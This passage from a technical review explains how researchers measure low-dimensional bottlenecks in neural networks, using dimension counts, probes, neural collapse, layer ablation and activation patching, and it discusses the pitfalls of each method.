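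$$(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta,\ \dots,\ \cos 50\theta,\ \sin 50\theta).$$

All 100 units have the same variance and no two are correlated, so the 100 eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are equal and the participation ratio is 100. Yet the points lie on a closed curve, where a single number is enough to specify a point's position. If there are enough points that each one's nearest neighbours lie along the curve, TwoNN gives a dimension of 1.

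The table compares this layer with three others, using the values that each measure would approach with unlimited data.

| 100-unit layer | Participation ratio | Entropy count $2^S$ | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent units with variance 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| the same, with one unit multiplied by 100 | 1.02 | 1.1 | 100 |
| the first layer plus a constant vector of length 100, mean not subtracted | 1.02 | 1.1 | 100 |
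| the closed curve | 100 | 100 | 1 |

*Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) likewise notes that principal component analysis, the standard way of finding the directions of greatest variance, gives the right intrinsic dimension only if the data lie on a flat surface. For example, it finds three dimensions for points spread over a sphere, although a latitude and a longitude are enough to locate each point.

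Multiplying all the activations by the same number changes none of these measures, but multiplying one unit's activations can change the participation ratio, as the second row shows. In a ReLU network, the next layer's weights can cancel the effect of this rescaling on the output, so two networks that compute the same function can have participation ratios of 100 and 1.02.

The third row shows why centring matters. A constant vector carries no information about the input, but unless it is subtracted, it counts as an enormous direction of variation. This happens in real networks because ReLU outputs are never negative and so have a positive mean. *Transforming Rank* (2026) reports that in untrained ReLU networks with skip connections, the effective rank collapses with depth at every width tested, and that normalising a block's output prevents this only if it includes subtracting the mean.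 To compare entropies across layers, including the entropies that show the mid-depth dip in language models, readers need to know whether the researchers centred the activations first.

Too few inputs make the variance-based counts too low. For $P$ inputs and $Q$ recorded units, Chun and colleagues found that

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_\text{measured}} \approx \frac1P + \frac1Q + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_\text{true}},$$

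provided that all three numbers are large and no input or unit dominates. When a researcher records the whole layer and wants the count for that layer alone, the $1/Q$ term drops out. A layer with a true value of 100 then measures about 50 with 100 inputs and 99 with 10,000. The bias comes from terms in the formula that multiply an input's activations by themselves, so their corrected estimator averages only over terms with different inputs. Entropy has a hard limit as well: 50 tokens can't give more than 5.6 bits.

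Noise has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. In *Through the Looking Glass*, each point is a token's average activation over a limited number of contexts. The noise left after averaging spreads over all dimensions and raises the participation ratio. The variance that produces this noise differed by a factor of 700 between the training runs being compared. *Through the Looking Glass* corrects for the noise by splitting the contexts into two halves and using the covariance between them, since independent noise cancels on average. TwoNN is also highly sensitive to noise. When the points are so dense that the distance between neighbours is smaller than the scale of the noise, TwoNN measures the dimension of the noise.

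### Jacot's theory of learned bottlenecks

*Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot, 2023) offers an explanation of why wide layers would use few dimensions in deep networks trained with weight decay, the penalty on the sum of squared weights.

The bottleneck rank of a function is the smallest $k$ for which the function splits into two steps, one that maps the input to $k$ numbers and one that computes the output from them. For example, a function that names a shape from its size, colour and number of corners has bottleneck rank 1 if the number of corners alone determines the name.

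The intuition, which *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) spells out, is that it takes less weight to carry a few dimensions forward than many. A weight matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its input along perpendicular directions, and their squares add up to the sum of its squared weights. To pass $k$ dimensions on unchanged, a layer needs $k$ singular values of 1, which costs $k$. Over 25 layers, carrying ten dimensions costs about 250 and carrying two costs about 50. For a network of depth $L$, Jacot writes the smallest possible cost of a function $f$ as

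$$R(f;L) \approx L\,R^{(0)}(f) + R^{(1)}(f).$$

The first term is the number of dimensions times the depth, so it dominates in deep networks. Jacot conjectures that $R^{(0)}$ equals the bottleneck rank, and he has proved this for many functions. In general, $R^{(0)}$ lies between the bottleneck rank and a local count of dimensions. For a function that copies points on a circle, the bottleneck rank is 2 and the local count is 1, the same discrepancy for curves as before.

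The second term penalises functions that change too abruptly. Without it, the theory would predict bottlenecks that are far too small, because a network can fit any training set through one dimension by placing each example at its own point on a line and then mapping each point to the right output. Such a function has to be very steep, and its penalty grows with the number of examples. Jacot often saw trained networks use too many dimensions, but never saw one fit the data with too few.

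The theory predicts that the first few layers reduce the input to $k$ dimensions, nearly all the middle layers keep about that many, and the last few expand them into the output. It also predicts that in nearly every layer, the weight matrix has $k$ singular values close to 1, while the others shrink towards zero as $1/\sqrt{L}$. Jacot tested this with a 25-layer network of width 200 on a synthetic task that depends on two numbers, and two singular values stood out in the middle layers.

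Small weights alone don't guarantee that the activations are low-dimensional. Jacot found a function for which the network with the smallest weights has activations that grow without limit as depth increases, and large enough activations could make even the leftover singular values matter. Large learning rates rule this out. Gradient descent with large steps can't settle in a narrow minimum, where a slight change in the weights changes the output a lot, and in wider minima the activations stay bounded at almost every layer. "Large" here means proportional to $1/L$, where $L$ is the depth, so the rate still falls as the network gets deeper.

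The proofs assume a fully connected network with a ReLU-like activation function, sufficient width and a total weight close to the minimum. Skip connections seem to break the argument, since they carry every dimension forward without adding to the total weight. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) proves that a preference for low rank remains in infinitely deep networks with skip connections, because of the weight matrices that lead into and out of the main path. It also warns that the preference may differ without weight decay.

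### Local rank and the information bottleneck

Patel and Shwartz Ziv (2024), in *Learning to Compress*, tried to connect this kind of compression to the information bottleneck. They defined a layer's local rank as

$$\mathrm{LR}_\ell = \text{average over inputs of } \operatorname{rank}(J_x p_\ell),$$

where $p_\ell$ is the layer's output before the activation function and $J_x p_\ell$ is the table of its slopes with respect to each input number. Local rank is the number of independent ways in which a small change to the input can change the layer. In practice they count only singular values above a threshold $\epsilon$.

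They proved that, for networks that classify correctly with the smallest possible weights, at least one layer has a bounded local rank. In experiments, the local rank of every layer fell late in training, in a three-layer network trained on synthetic data and in a four-layer network trained on handwritten digits. They identify this fall with the disputed compression phase.

The link to mutual information is exact only when the input and target follow a joint Gaussian distribution. In that case, the best representation is a linear map plus noise, and its rank rises by one each time the trade-off weight $\beta$ passes a critical value. For image data, the evidence is a correlation. Local rank rose and accuracy fell as $\beta$ increased, which is odd because a larger $\beta$ is supposed to give more weight to information about the label. The threshold also brings back the problem of blurring,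 because a direction that shrinks below $\epsilon$ drops out of the count even though the activations may still distinguish every input.

### Neural collapse

The best-known example of a trained classifier using few dimensions is in the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training set. Across three architectures and seven datasets, the activations for each class converged towards a single point. The class averages became equally far apart, and the final layer came to assign each input to the class whose average was closest to the input's activations.

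With ten balanced classes, the ten points form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle, and the participation ratio is 9. The class averages cannot span more than nine dimensions, because $C$ averages, once centred, span at most $C-1$ (Cheong, 2025, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Information Theory and Geometry*). The substantial finding is that the variation within each class nearly disappears in the training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that this collapse need not carry over to test images, and that in some settings more collapse went with worse test performance.

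$C-1$ is not a minimum either. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) studies a simplified model in which the features entering the last few layers can take any value. With weight decay, at least four layers and at least six classes, the paper constructs solutions that have a lower regularized loss than full collapse and use only about $\sqrt{C}$ dimensions. For ten classes, the construction uses five units and assigns each class a different one of their ten possible pairs. A ReLU near the end then expands the five dimensions back to ten. In real networks, strong weight decay, high learning rates and narrow layers all lowered the rank.

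In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2024) extended the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. They argued that researchers keep finding collapsed solutions, despite their higher loss, because these solutions are more common among the places where training can end up. The number of dimensions a layer uses thus depends partly on the optimiser as well as on the task.

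### The tunnel effect

Compression often begins well before the penultimate layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe on every layer of several image classifiers. They also estimated each layer's rank by counting the singular values of its covariance matrix that were larger than a thousandth of the largest. In VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the probe reached 95% of the final accuracy at layer 7. Over the remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, accuracy barely rose, while the rank fell to about the number of classes. Adding layers to a plain network only lengthened the tunnel, and training on more classes shortened it.

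The tunnel hurt performance on other tasks. The accuracy of linear probes trained to recognise ten classes from a different dataset usually peaked just before the tunnel, then fell along with the rank. The compressed layers kept the information that separated the original classes but made other distinctions harder for a linear probe to recover.

When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel layers to their weights from before training, performance dropped sharply, so the trained network does depend on them. A probe reads one layer directly, but the network's own output has to pass through all the later layers.

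Later work shows that the tunnel's length depends on the set-up. According to *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), training the same network on images of 224 × 224 pixels instead of 32 × 32 shortened the tunnel from layers 9–16 to layers 13–16. The length also depends on the accuracy cut-off. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) used a cut-off of 99% of the final accuracy, which its standard ResNets (image classifiers with skip connections) reached only at the last layer.

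The same paper shows that the softmax temperature can greatly change the count. Softmax divides the class scores by the temperature, then turns them into probabilities. Training at a high temperature reduced the rank of a ResNet-50's scores on the thousand-class ImageNet from 947 to 128. On a hundred-class version, the rank fell from 99 to 27, and the loss of transfer accuracy between the best layer and the last rose from 5% to 50%. In theory, two dimensions are enough for any number of classes, because if the classes sit around a circle, each one is the furthest point in its own direction. A rank of 27 therefore doesn't mean that the network uses 27 features.

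A more collapsed layer can also transfer worse than another layer in the same network. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), the more collapsed of two layers had a lower error rate on the original classes (12.6% against 15.5%) but a much higher average error rate on eight other datasets (66% against 42%).

The count also depends on when in training it is taken. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) used RankMe, an entropy-based count of dimensions, to track small transformers through training. At the lowest point, one model's first layer used 14.8 dimensions and its last used only 2.3. After the model learned the task, the middle layers expanded again while the last stayed compressed. A single measurement during training could have shown a bottleneck in the middle layers that later disappeared.

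### Information spread over many units

A layer with a low dimension count uses few directions, but it may use nearly all of its units. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) randomly picked 20% of the 2,048 penultimate units of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe on those roughly 410 units came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe on the whole layer. Different random picks gave nearly the same result.

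The number of units a probe can do without depends on the task. Nanda and colleagues could discard 90% of a layer's units on CIFAR-10 while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy. At the same threshold, they could discard only half the units on CIFAR-100 and 20% on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. A random subset of more than about 20% of the units did roughly as well as the same number of top principal components. This redundancy requires a wide layer. When they retrained the network with only eight units in its penultimate layer, it needed nearly all eight.

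Anyone looking for the few units that matter therefore needs to compare the units they select with a random subset of the same size. If 410 units selected by an elaborate score support 95% of the accuracy, that doesn't show a bottleneck, because 410 units chosen at random would have done as well.

Removing units one at a time fails for the opposite reason. Suppose 1,000 units each output the same signal plus independent noise with the same variance as the signal, and the next layer averages them. Removing any one unit hardly changes the average, so the search finds no important units. But the layer does have a bottleneck, spread across many units. Its participation ratio is only about 4 because the shared signal forms one dominant direction.

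Redundant units can also seem essential. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues distinguish units whose activity duplicates that of others from units the network can lose without changing its output. In a version of their construction, two units both output $u$, and the next layer gives them weights of 50.5 and −49.5, so their weighted sum is $u$. Removing the second unit changes the sum to $50.5u$, although that unit carried no information the first one lacked.

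They also construct the reverse case by giving a network extra units that vary independently of the rest but have outgoing weights of zero. These units raise the dimension count and add information about the input but don't change the output. A low count supports the geometric claim that, for these inputs and at this scale, the activations vary mostly along a few directions. Even one direction can hold a different value for every input, so a low count doesn't limit the information in the layer. It also doesn't show that the network relies on the directions with the most variance.

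## Telling what a layer contains from what the network uses

Information estimates and dimension counts can't show whether the network uses what a layer contains. Probes describe the contents more specifically, but they can't show whether the network uses them either. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Linear probes

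The usual probe is a linear model that reads a property of the input off the activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained one for each layer of several image classifiers:

1. Freeze the network, run labelled images through it and record the activations $h_k$ at layer $k$.
2. Train a classifier on those activations, $f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$. It computes one weighted sum per class and turns the sums into probabilities.
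3. Measure the classifier's error on images it was not trained on.
4. Repeat with a new classifier at the next layer.

Only $W$ and $b$ change during training, so the probe can't affect the network. The fitting problem is also convex, which means any local minimum is also a global minimum.

In a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the thousand ImageNet classes, the probe error was 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once, by one percentage point. Part of the fall could be because later probes received more numbers. Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the whole image, so an early probe received 256 numbers and a late one 2,048. But the error still fell from 77% to 51% between blocks 8 and 13, where every probe received 1,024 numbers.

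The data processing inequality implies that the later blocks can't contain more information about the class than the earlier ones, so the increase was in the information a linear decoder can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion and a printout of the image file as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but only the picture would help someone standing near the lion. The network's last layer is a linear classifier, so training pushes the layers before it towards a format it can use.

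A jump in probe accuracy therefore marks the layer where a property becomes easy to read, even though earlier layers already contained the information. A drop in accuracy may only mean that the layer encodes the information differently.

Probes can also reveal a part of the network that carries nothing useful. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers, too deep to train normally, and added one long skip connection past the first half. The network then learned to classify handwritten digits. Probes showed that no useful signal was getting through the first half, even though its weights weren't zero. This couldn't be seen from the training error, which was falling.

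### What to compare a probe with

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising, or by relying on something already obvious in the input. Researchers use three main controls to rule out these explanations.

One way to check a probe's result is to train the same probe on random labels. Hewitt and Liang proposed this in 2019 and called it a control task. To check a probe for parts of speech, for example, they give each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising words. If it scores 97% on the real tags and 95% on the random ones, the 97% is weak evidence that the layer represents grammar. It would be much more convincing if the probe scored only 60% on the random tags.

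Another control, which Voita and Titov introduced in 2020, measures how many bits it takes to describe the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender transmits the first block of labels uncompressed, and both sides train the same probe on it. They use that probe's predictions to compress the second block, retrain on both blocks, and carry on. The total is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{i\ge 2}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block } i} -\log_2 f_{i-1}(y_j\mid h_j),$$

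where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $K$ is the number of classes and $f_{i-1}$ is the probe trained on everything before block $i$. Suppose there are 1,000 labels from two equally common classes, which would take 1,000 bits uncompressed. A probe that becomes accurate after 50 examples might cut this to 150 bits, while one that needs 800 examples saves very little, even if both end up equally accurate. The short description shows that the property is easy to extract.

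The third control is to run the whole analysis on an untrained network. In Alain and Bengio's digit classifier, the probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers before any training, because random weights followed by ReLUs make digits easier for a linear classifier to separate.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how misleading results can be without this control. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper reproduces the mistake with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. Some of the randomized model's activations correlated significantly with whether a film review was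 positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the spurious correlations. The probe result is harder to deal with, because it is large and reproducible. The paper therefore replaces "better than chance" with "better than untrained copies of the same network". It trains the probe on $B$ random copies as well as on the real model and computes

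$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B+1}.$$

With 100 copies the smallest possible value is about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05, so the test is cheap.

For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the copies with random weights, although the later layers came closer. The probe read an average over all the words in a review, which contains a lot of information about which words occurred even when the weights are random. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

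The paper's third test concerned a claim that language models contain a map of the world. In Pythia-160M, a linear probe on the token embeddings, before any layer had run, explained about 45% of the variance in the latitude and longitude of named places. Replacing the trained layers with random ones, while keeping the real embeddings, reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers instead raised it slightly from 45%, and by the last layers the gap between trained and random was well beyond chance. The trained layers do add geographical structure, but comparing the probe's results with guessing would have credited them with a lot that was already in the embeddings.

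A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, because the test only shows whether training made the property easier to read there. For a bottleneck, it matters both whether the property gets through and whether the network learned to preserve it.

### Predicting the activations from the features

Even a well-controlled probe can't show how much of a layer is devoted to a property. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from wav2vec2, a speech model. A probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. The two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes, so these scores don't show which property takes up more of the representation.

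Their alternative, the encoding probe, works in the opposite direction, using linear regression to predict the activations from features such as speaker, speech sound, pitch and word meaning. Its error is the share of the variance in the activations that the features leave unexplained. The rise in error after refitting without one group of features measures how much that group contributed beyond the others. These contributions are comparable because they are all shares of the same variance. The method also accounts for correlated features. If grammatical category were decodable only because it correlates with particular words, removing it while keeping word meaning would not raise the error.

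In the standard wav2vec2, and in a version tuned to transcribe speech, the speaker's identity contributed less than either the acoustic features or the speech sounds, even though it was easy to decode. In a version tuned to recognise speakers, the top layers represented almost nothing but the speaker's identity, since nearly all of their variance was unexplained without the speaker labels. An ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from those layers. In BERT and in the speech models, grammar and word meaning each made a separate contribution, and word meaning contributed more.

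Shen and colleagues warn that the rankings are approximate, because a group with more numbers in it tends to get more credit, and that the method is purely observational. A feature that accounts for little of the variance can still be important to the network. Suppose one unit outputs 1 or −1 depending on shape, and another 0.01 or −0.01 depending on colour. Shape accounts for 99.99% of the variance, but the next layer can multiply the second unit's output by a thousand and base the whole answer on colour.

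### What survives on the way to a one-word answer

The end of a language model looks like an ideal place for a bottleneck, since a large residual stream has to produce a single token. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured what information reaches that point. They showed images to three vision-language models and asked whether a certain object was present, requiring a one-word reply. They then trained linear probes to recover details of the image, most of them irrelevant to the question.

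The probes read three stages: the residual stream, the output of a tuned lens, and the logits. A tuned lens is a learned map that converts the residual stream at any layer into scores for possible next tokens. Fedzechkina and colleagues kept only the scores for "yes" and "no", which gave two numbers per layer. The logits are the final scores from which the model chooses its next token. For this stage, they varied how many of the highest-scoring tokens the probe could see, and simulated an attacker who sees only the top 20 logits for each query, which is what many commercial interfaces reveal.

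The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three columns are for computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and the last is for ordinary photographs paired with questions about something other than people.

| What the probe could read | Colour of the queried object (chance 12%) | Size of the queried object (chance 50%) | Average error in counting the other objects (baseline 2.00) | Is there a person? (chance 50%) |
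|---|---|---|---|---|
| residual stream, best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 | 94% |
| "yes" and "no" scores at every layer | 62% | 81% | 1.13 | 75% |
| final logits, top 2 | 14% | 56% | 1.78 | 50% |
| final logits, two per layer of the model | 85% | 81% | 1.27 | 73% |
| the same, with only 20 visible per query | 45% | 66% | 1.58 | 52% |

The top two logits are close to a real bottleneck for a linear probe. Across the three models Fedzechkina and colleagues tested, a probe given only these two numbers identified which of three types of image noise was present in 37 to 51% of the computer-generated scenes, when guessing would give 33%. They call the noise, which does affect the answer, highly predictable even from the two logits, but their figures support a weaker claim.

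Far more information gets through with 66 to 82 logits, depending on the model. The colour result is partly trivial because the question often mentioned the colour. But the probes also recovered object properties that the question hadn't mentioned and, to a lesser extent, facts about the rest of the scene. Some of the low scores are due more to the limits of the linear probe than to those of the channel. A small convolutional network raised the accuracy of detecting people from 75% to 90% using the "yes" and "no" scores at every layer.

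The full set of logits is a cut, so it must contain everything the answer needs, but it can also contain information the answer doesn't need. For example, the logits also contained the number of background objects, but according to Fedzechkina and colleagues, such details did not in practice change the probability of "yes" or "no". Even a narrow channel can carry plenty of information that the task doesn't need, so finding a concept in a bottleneck is not evidence that the network used it.

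### Removing and copying activations

Interventions test directly whether the network uses a property. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) sensibly reserves them for properties that first pass a probing test. The probes must beat controls with shuffled and random targets by a margin fixed in advance. The intervention then erases the properties that passed from the activations.

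The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Something has to take its place, and there are three common choices:

- **Zero.** This is easy but can do collateral damage. If a unit outputs 10 for circles and 11 for squares, the next layer has adapted to values around 10.5. Setting the unit to 0 removes the information about shape but also shifts everything downstream.
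- **The mean.** Setting the unit to 10.5 removes the shape and keeps the usual level. But if the unit outputs −1 or 1, its mean is 0, a value that it never produces.
- **A resampled value.** The researcher copies the unit's activation from another input picked at random. The value is always realistic, but the combination may not be. One unit may now indicate a circle while its neighbour indicates four corners.

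Skipping a layer is the same as zero-ablating everything it adds. In a transformer, this leaves the residual stream unchanged, so $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}$, and whatever earlier layers added is still available. In a network without skip connections, zeroing a layer's output would leave nothing to pass on to later layers.

Ablating a complete cut always destroys performance, whatever the cut contains, because the output then carries no information about the input. An ablation is informative only if it removes part of the cut and leaves the rest, as Anthropic did with the J-space.

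Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the network on a circle and saves the activations at one place, then runs it on a square and inserts the saved activations there. If the network now answers "circle", those activations are enough to change its answer. Patching between inputs that differ in only one respect shows whether that difference matters to the answer. For the network trained on red circles and blue squares, patching between a red circle and a blue circle would show whether it relies on colour.

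### Necessary and sufficient are different results

A component is necessary if the network fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the other candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of components that are sufficient but not necessary. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, both copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

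| Intervention | Output when $X=1$ | Output when $X=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 |
| set $A$ to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| copy $A$ from a run with the other input | 1 | 1 |

Ablating either $A$ or $B$ alone changes nothing, so neither is necessary. Each is sufficient, since the network works perfectly with the other set to 0. A search for the smallest set of components that preserves the behaviour could return $A$ alone or $B$ alone, and a preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose one over the other.

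The last row shows that the result of patching depends on the direction. Copying $A$ from a run with $X=1$ into a run with $X=0$ changes the output, so $A$ has an influence. Copying in the other direction has no effect because $B$ alone is enough to keep the output the same. Someone who tried only the second direction would conclude that $A$ was irrelevant.

The claim that a network has a functional bottleneck is about necessity, so it requires an ablation that destroys the task. A successful patch isn't enough, because other routes might do the same job. But ablating components one at a time misses $A$ and $B$, just as it misses redundant units in a wide layer. Testing every pair would find $A$ and $B$ here, but in a large model the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test.

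### Adding noise until the answer suffers

Ablation is all or nothing. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, developed a gradual version that also gives a result in bits. They take a trained image classifier and mix noise into the activations $R$ at one layer:

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(\mu_R,\sigma_R^2).$$

Each activation has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 1, it passes unchanged. At 0, noise with the same mean and variance replaces it completely. The network's weights stay fixed, and an optimiser adjusts the $\lambda$ values for each image to minimise

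$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal L_I.$$

The first term is the classification error, and the second is a penalty on the information that gets through. This is the bottleneck objective with $\beta$ now multiplying the information about the input. The optimiser starts with almost no noise and adds more where it does little harm to classification.

The information estimate compares the distribution of $Z$ for a given $R$ with plain noise, and it is never lower than the true mutual information $I(R;Z)$. For one normally distributed activation with $\lambda=0.5$, the estimate is 0.64 bits and the true value is 0.5. At $\lambda=0.9$ the estimate is 3.2 bits, and it goes to infinity as the noise vanishes, as it must for exact activations. Schulz and colleagues treat the activations as independent, which can only raise the estimate further. So if the classifier still succeeds with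 a total of 50 bits, it needs at most 50 bits from that layer for that image, and possibly far fewer.

In a photograph of monkeys, the faces scored up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scored close to zero. A score of exactly zero guarantees that the region isn't necessary. Schulz and colleagues add that the network might still use the region when there is no noise, which is the same problem as with $A$ and $B$.

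Another weakness of the per-image version is that its optimisation uses the target class, so it can remove evidence for the other classes. After optimisation, the classifier usually gave the target a probability close to 1, which Schulz and colleagues take as a sign that only evidence against the target had been removed. Their other version trains a second network to predict the $\lambda$ values from the activations, so it doesn't need the target class for a new image.

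### Reading a profile of layer importance

A common way to look for bottlenecks in a language model is to skip each layer in turn and plot the damage. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, did this for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, as part of a method for making models smaller. They measured damage by perplexity. The intact model had a perplexity of 6.67 on a standard test text, which means it was about as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 6.67 equally likely ones.

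They report averages for six groups of layers with similar activations. The third column converts the increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, into extra bits of uncertainty per token, $\log_2\frac{6.67+\Delta}{6.67}$. Because this value is calculated from an average perplexity, it is an upper limit on the group's average in bits. The last column gives the accuracy of the logit lens, which applies the model's output step directly to an intermediate layer to see whether that layer already predicts the next token.

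| Layers | Average rise in perplexity when skipping one | Extra bits per token, at most | Logit-lens accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 and 25–27 | 312.4 | 5.6 | 2–78% |
| 3–6 | 14.2 | 1.6 | 12–18% |
| 7–12 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 21–24% |
| 13–17 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 26–31% |
| 18–21 | 42.8 | 2.9 | 35–52% |
| 22–24 | 118.5 | 4.2 | 58–69% |

The layers at the ends of the model seem to matter more than the middle layers, any one of which can be skipped with little harm. But we can infer little from this about how much information the stream contains at that depth. Skipping layer 10 removes only what layer 10 would have added, so the result could be the same whether the stream carries a great deal of information at that point or very little.

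The figure of 312.4 also doesn't show that the last three layers are critical, because it averages over three layers at the start and three at the end, which the method grouped together because their activations are similar. The six increases add up to about 1,874. The data in the table can't rule out that layer 0 alone accounts for 1,800 of that, in which case the other five would average only about 15, roughly the same as layers 3 to 6.

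The rise from layer 18 onwards is easier to interpret because those groups don't mix the two ends. It coincides with a steep rise in logit-lens accuracy, so these layers seem to convert the stream into a form that the output step can use. Skipping one would interrupt that conversion even if no information were lost. A high value in this profile can therefore come from the conversion, so it isn't evidence of a bottleneck.

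The profile also changes with the intervention. Most of the layers where noise did the most damage in Sahoo and colleagues' 28-layer mathematics model (6 to 9 and 13) are among those that did the least damage when skipped in Usama and Jung's results. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but a plausible reason for the mismatch is that noise corrupts what the stream already carries, whereas skipping a layer leaves it intact. Noise is therefore the more relevant test for locating a bottleneck in the stream.

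The effects of removing single layers also don't show what happens when several are removed at once, because the network may be able to do without either of two layers but not both. Usama and Jung removed 14 of the 28 layers in two ways. Removing the layers that changed their input least raised the perplexity to 176,657, while keeping one layer from each of 14 groups of similar layers raised it to 2,280.

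### When later layers compensate

In the example with $A$ and $B$, both copies work all the time. Language models can also have a backup that becomes active only after an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer at a time during factual recall and found that another attention layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token.

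Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer, and a late MLP subtracts 1. If we ablate the attention layer, a later attention layer might add 1.5 more than before, and the MLP might stop subtracting. The logit would then fall by only 0.5, so someone who looked only at the output would underestimate the ablated layer's contribution by a factor of six.

McGrath and colleagues saw the effect even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages the network to develop backups. They also found that removing a layer affected only a small number of later ones, which makes it feasible to look for the layers that compensate.

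Measuring both the direct and the total effect solves this problem. The direct effect is the effect of ablating the layer while holding all later components at their values from the normal run, which is 3 in this example. The total effect, 0.5, includes the response of those components. The difference is the compensation, and a second ablation, of the components that responded, can confirm it. The direct effect describes what the layer does in the intact model. The total effect is the right measure for claims about a functional bottleneck, because the task doesn't require a layer that the model can immediately replace.

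### Patches that work through dormant directions

Patching often targets a single direction in a layer instead of the whole layer, since a concept may occupy only one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that such a patch can succeed even when the network doesn't use that direction for the concept.

A layer of two units is enough to see how. The first unit outputs 1 for circles and −1 for squares, but the next layer ignores it. The second unit would strongly affect the answer, but it is dormant: it outputs 0 for every picture. The network gets the shape by some other route. Now someone searches for the direction that best controls the answer and finds the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. They patch the component along $v$ from a circle, $(1,0)$, into a square, $(-1,0)$:

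$$(-1,0) + \bigl[(2,0)\cdot v\bigr]\,v = (-1,0)+(1,1) = (0,1).$$

The second unit is now at 1, which never happens normally, and the answer switches to "circle". The direction $v$ correlates with shape because of the first unit and affects the answer because of the second. The network never read the shape from $v$, although the result makes it look as if the layer stores the shape there and the network uses it.

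Two checks expose the problem. The first is to patch the whole layer, which gives $(1,0)$ and has no effect on the answer. It is suspicious for patching part of a layer to have more effect than patching all of it. The second is to split the direction into the part that the next layer ignores and the part that it reads, then patch only the part that it reads. This leaves the second unit at 0, and the effect disappears.

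In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They also argued that the examples found in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The first objection has some merit. An MLP's hidden layer is so much wider than the stream it writes to that typically at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the stream. Almost any direction in the layer, including those the network uses, will therefore have some part that the next step ignores, so having such a part can't be enough to discredit a direction.

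The reply doesn't change the arithmetic, however, and the two checks take very little work. The dispute is about how often this happens in practice. A researcher who searches for a direction has more reason to worry than one who chose it beforehand, because a search for directions that influence the output will find dormant ones if they are useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites related results in which such flexible searches succeeded even on random networks. Untrained copies are therefore as useful a control for patching as for probes.

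### Activations the network has never seen

Most interventions put the network into states that never occurred in training, and setting the dormant unit to 1 is an extreme case. If the network then fails, the cause may be the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of information.

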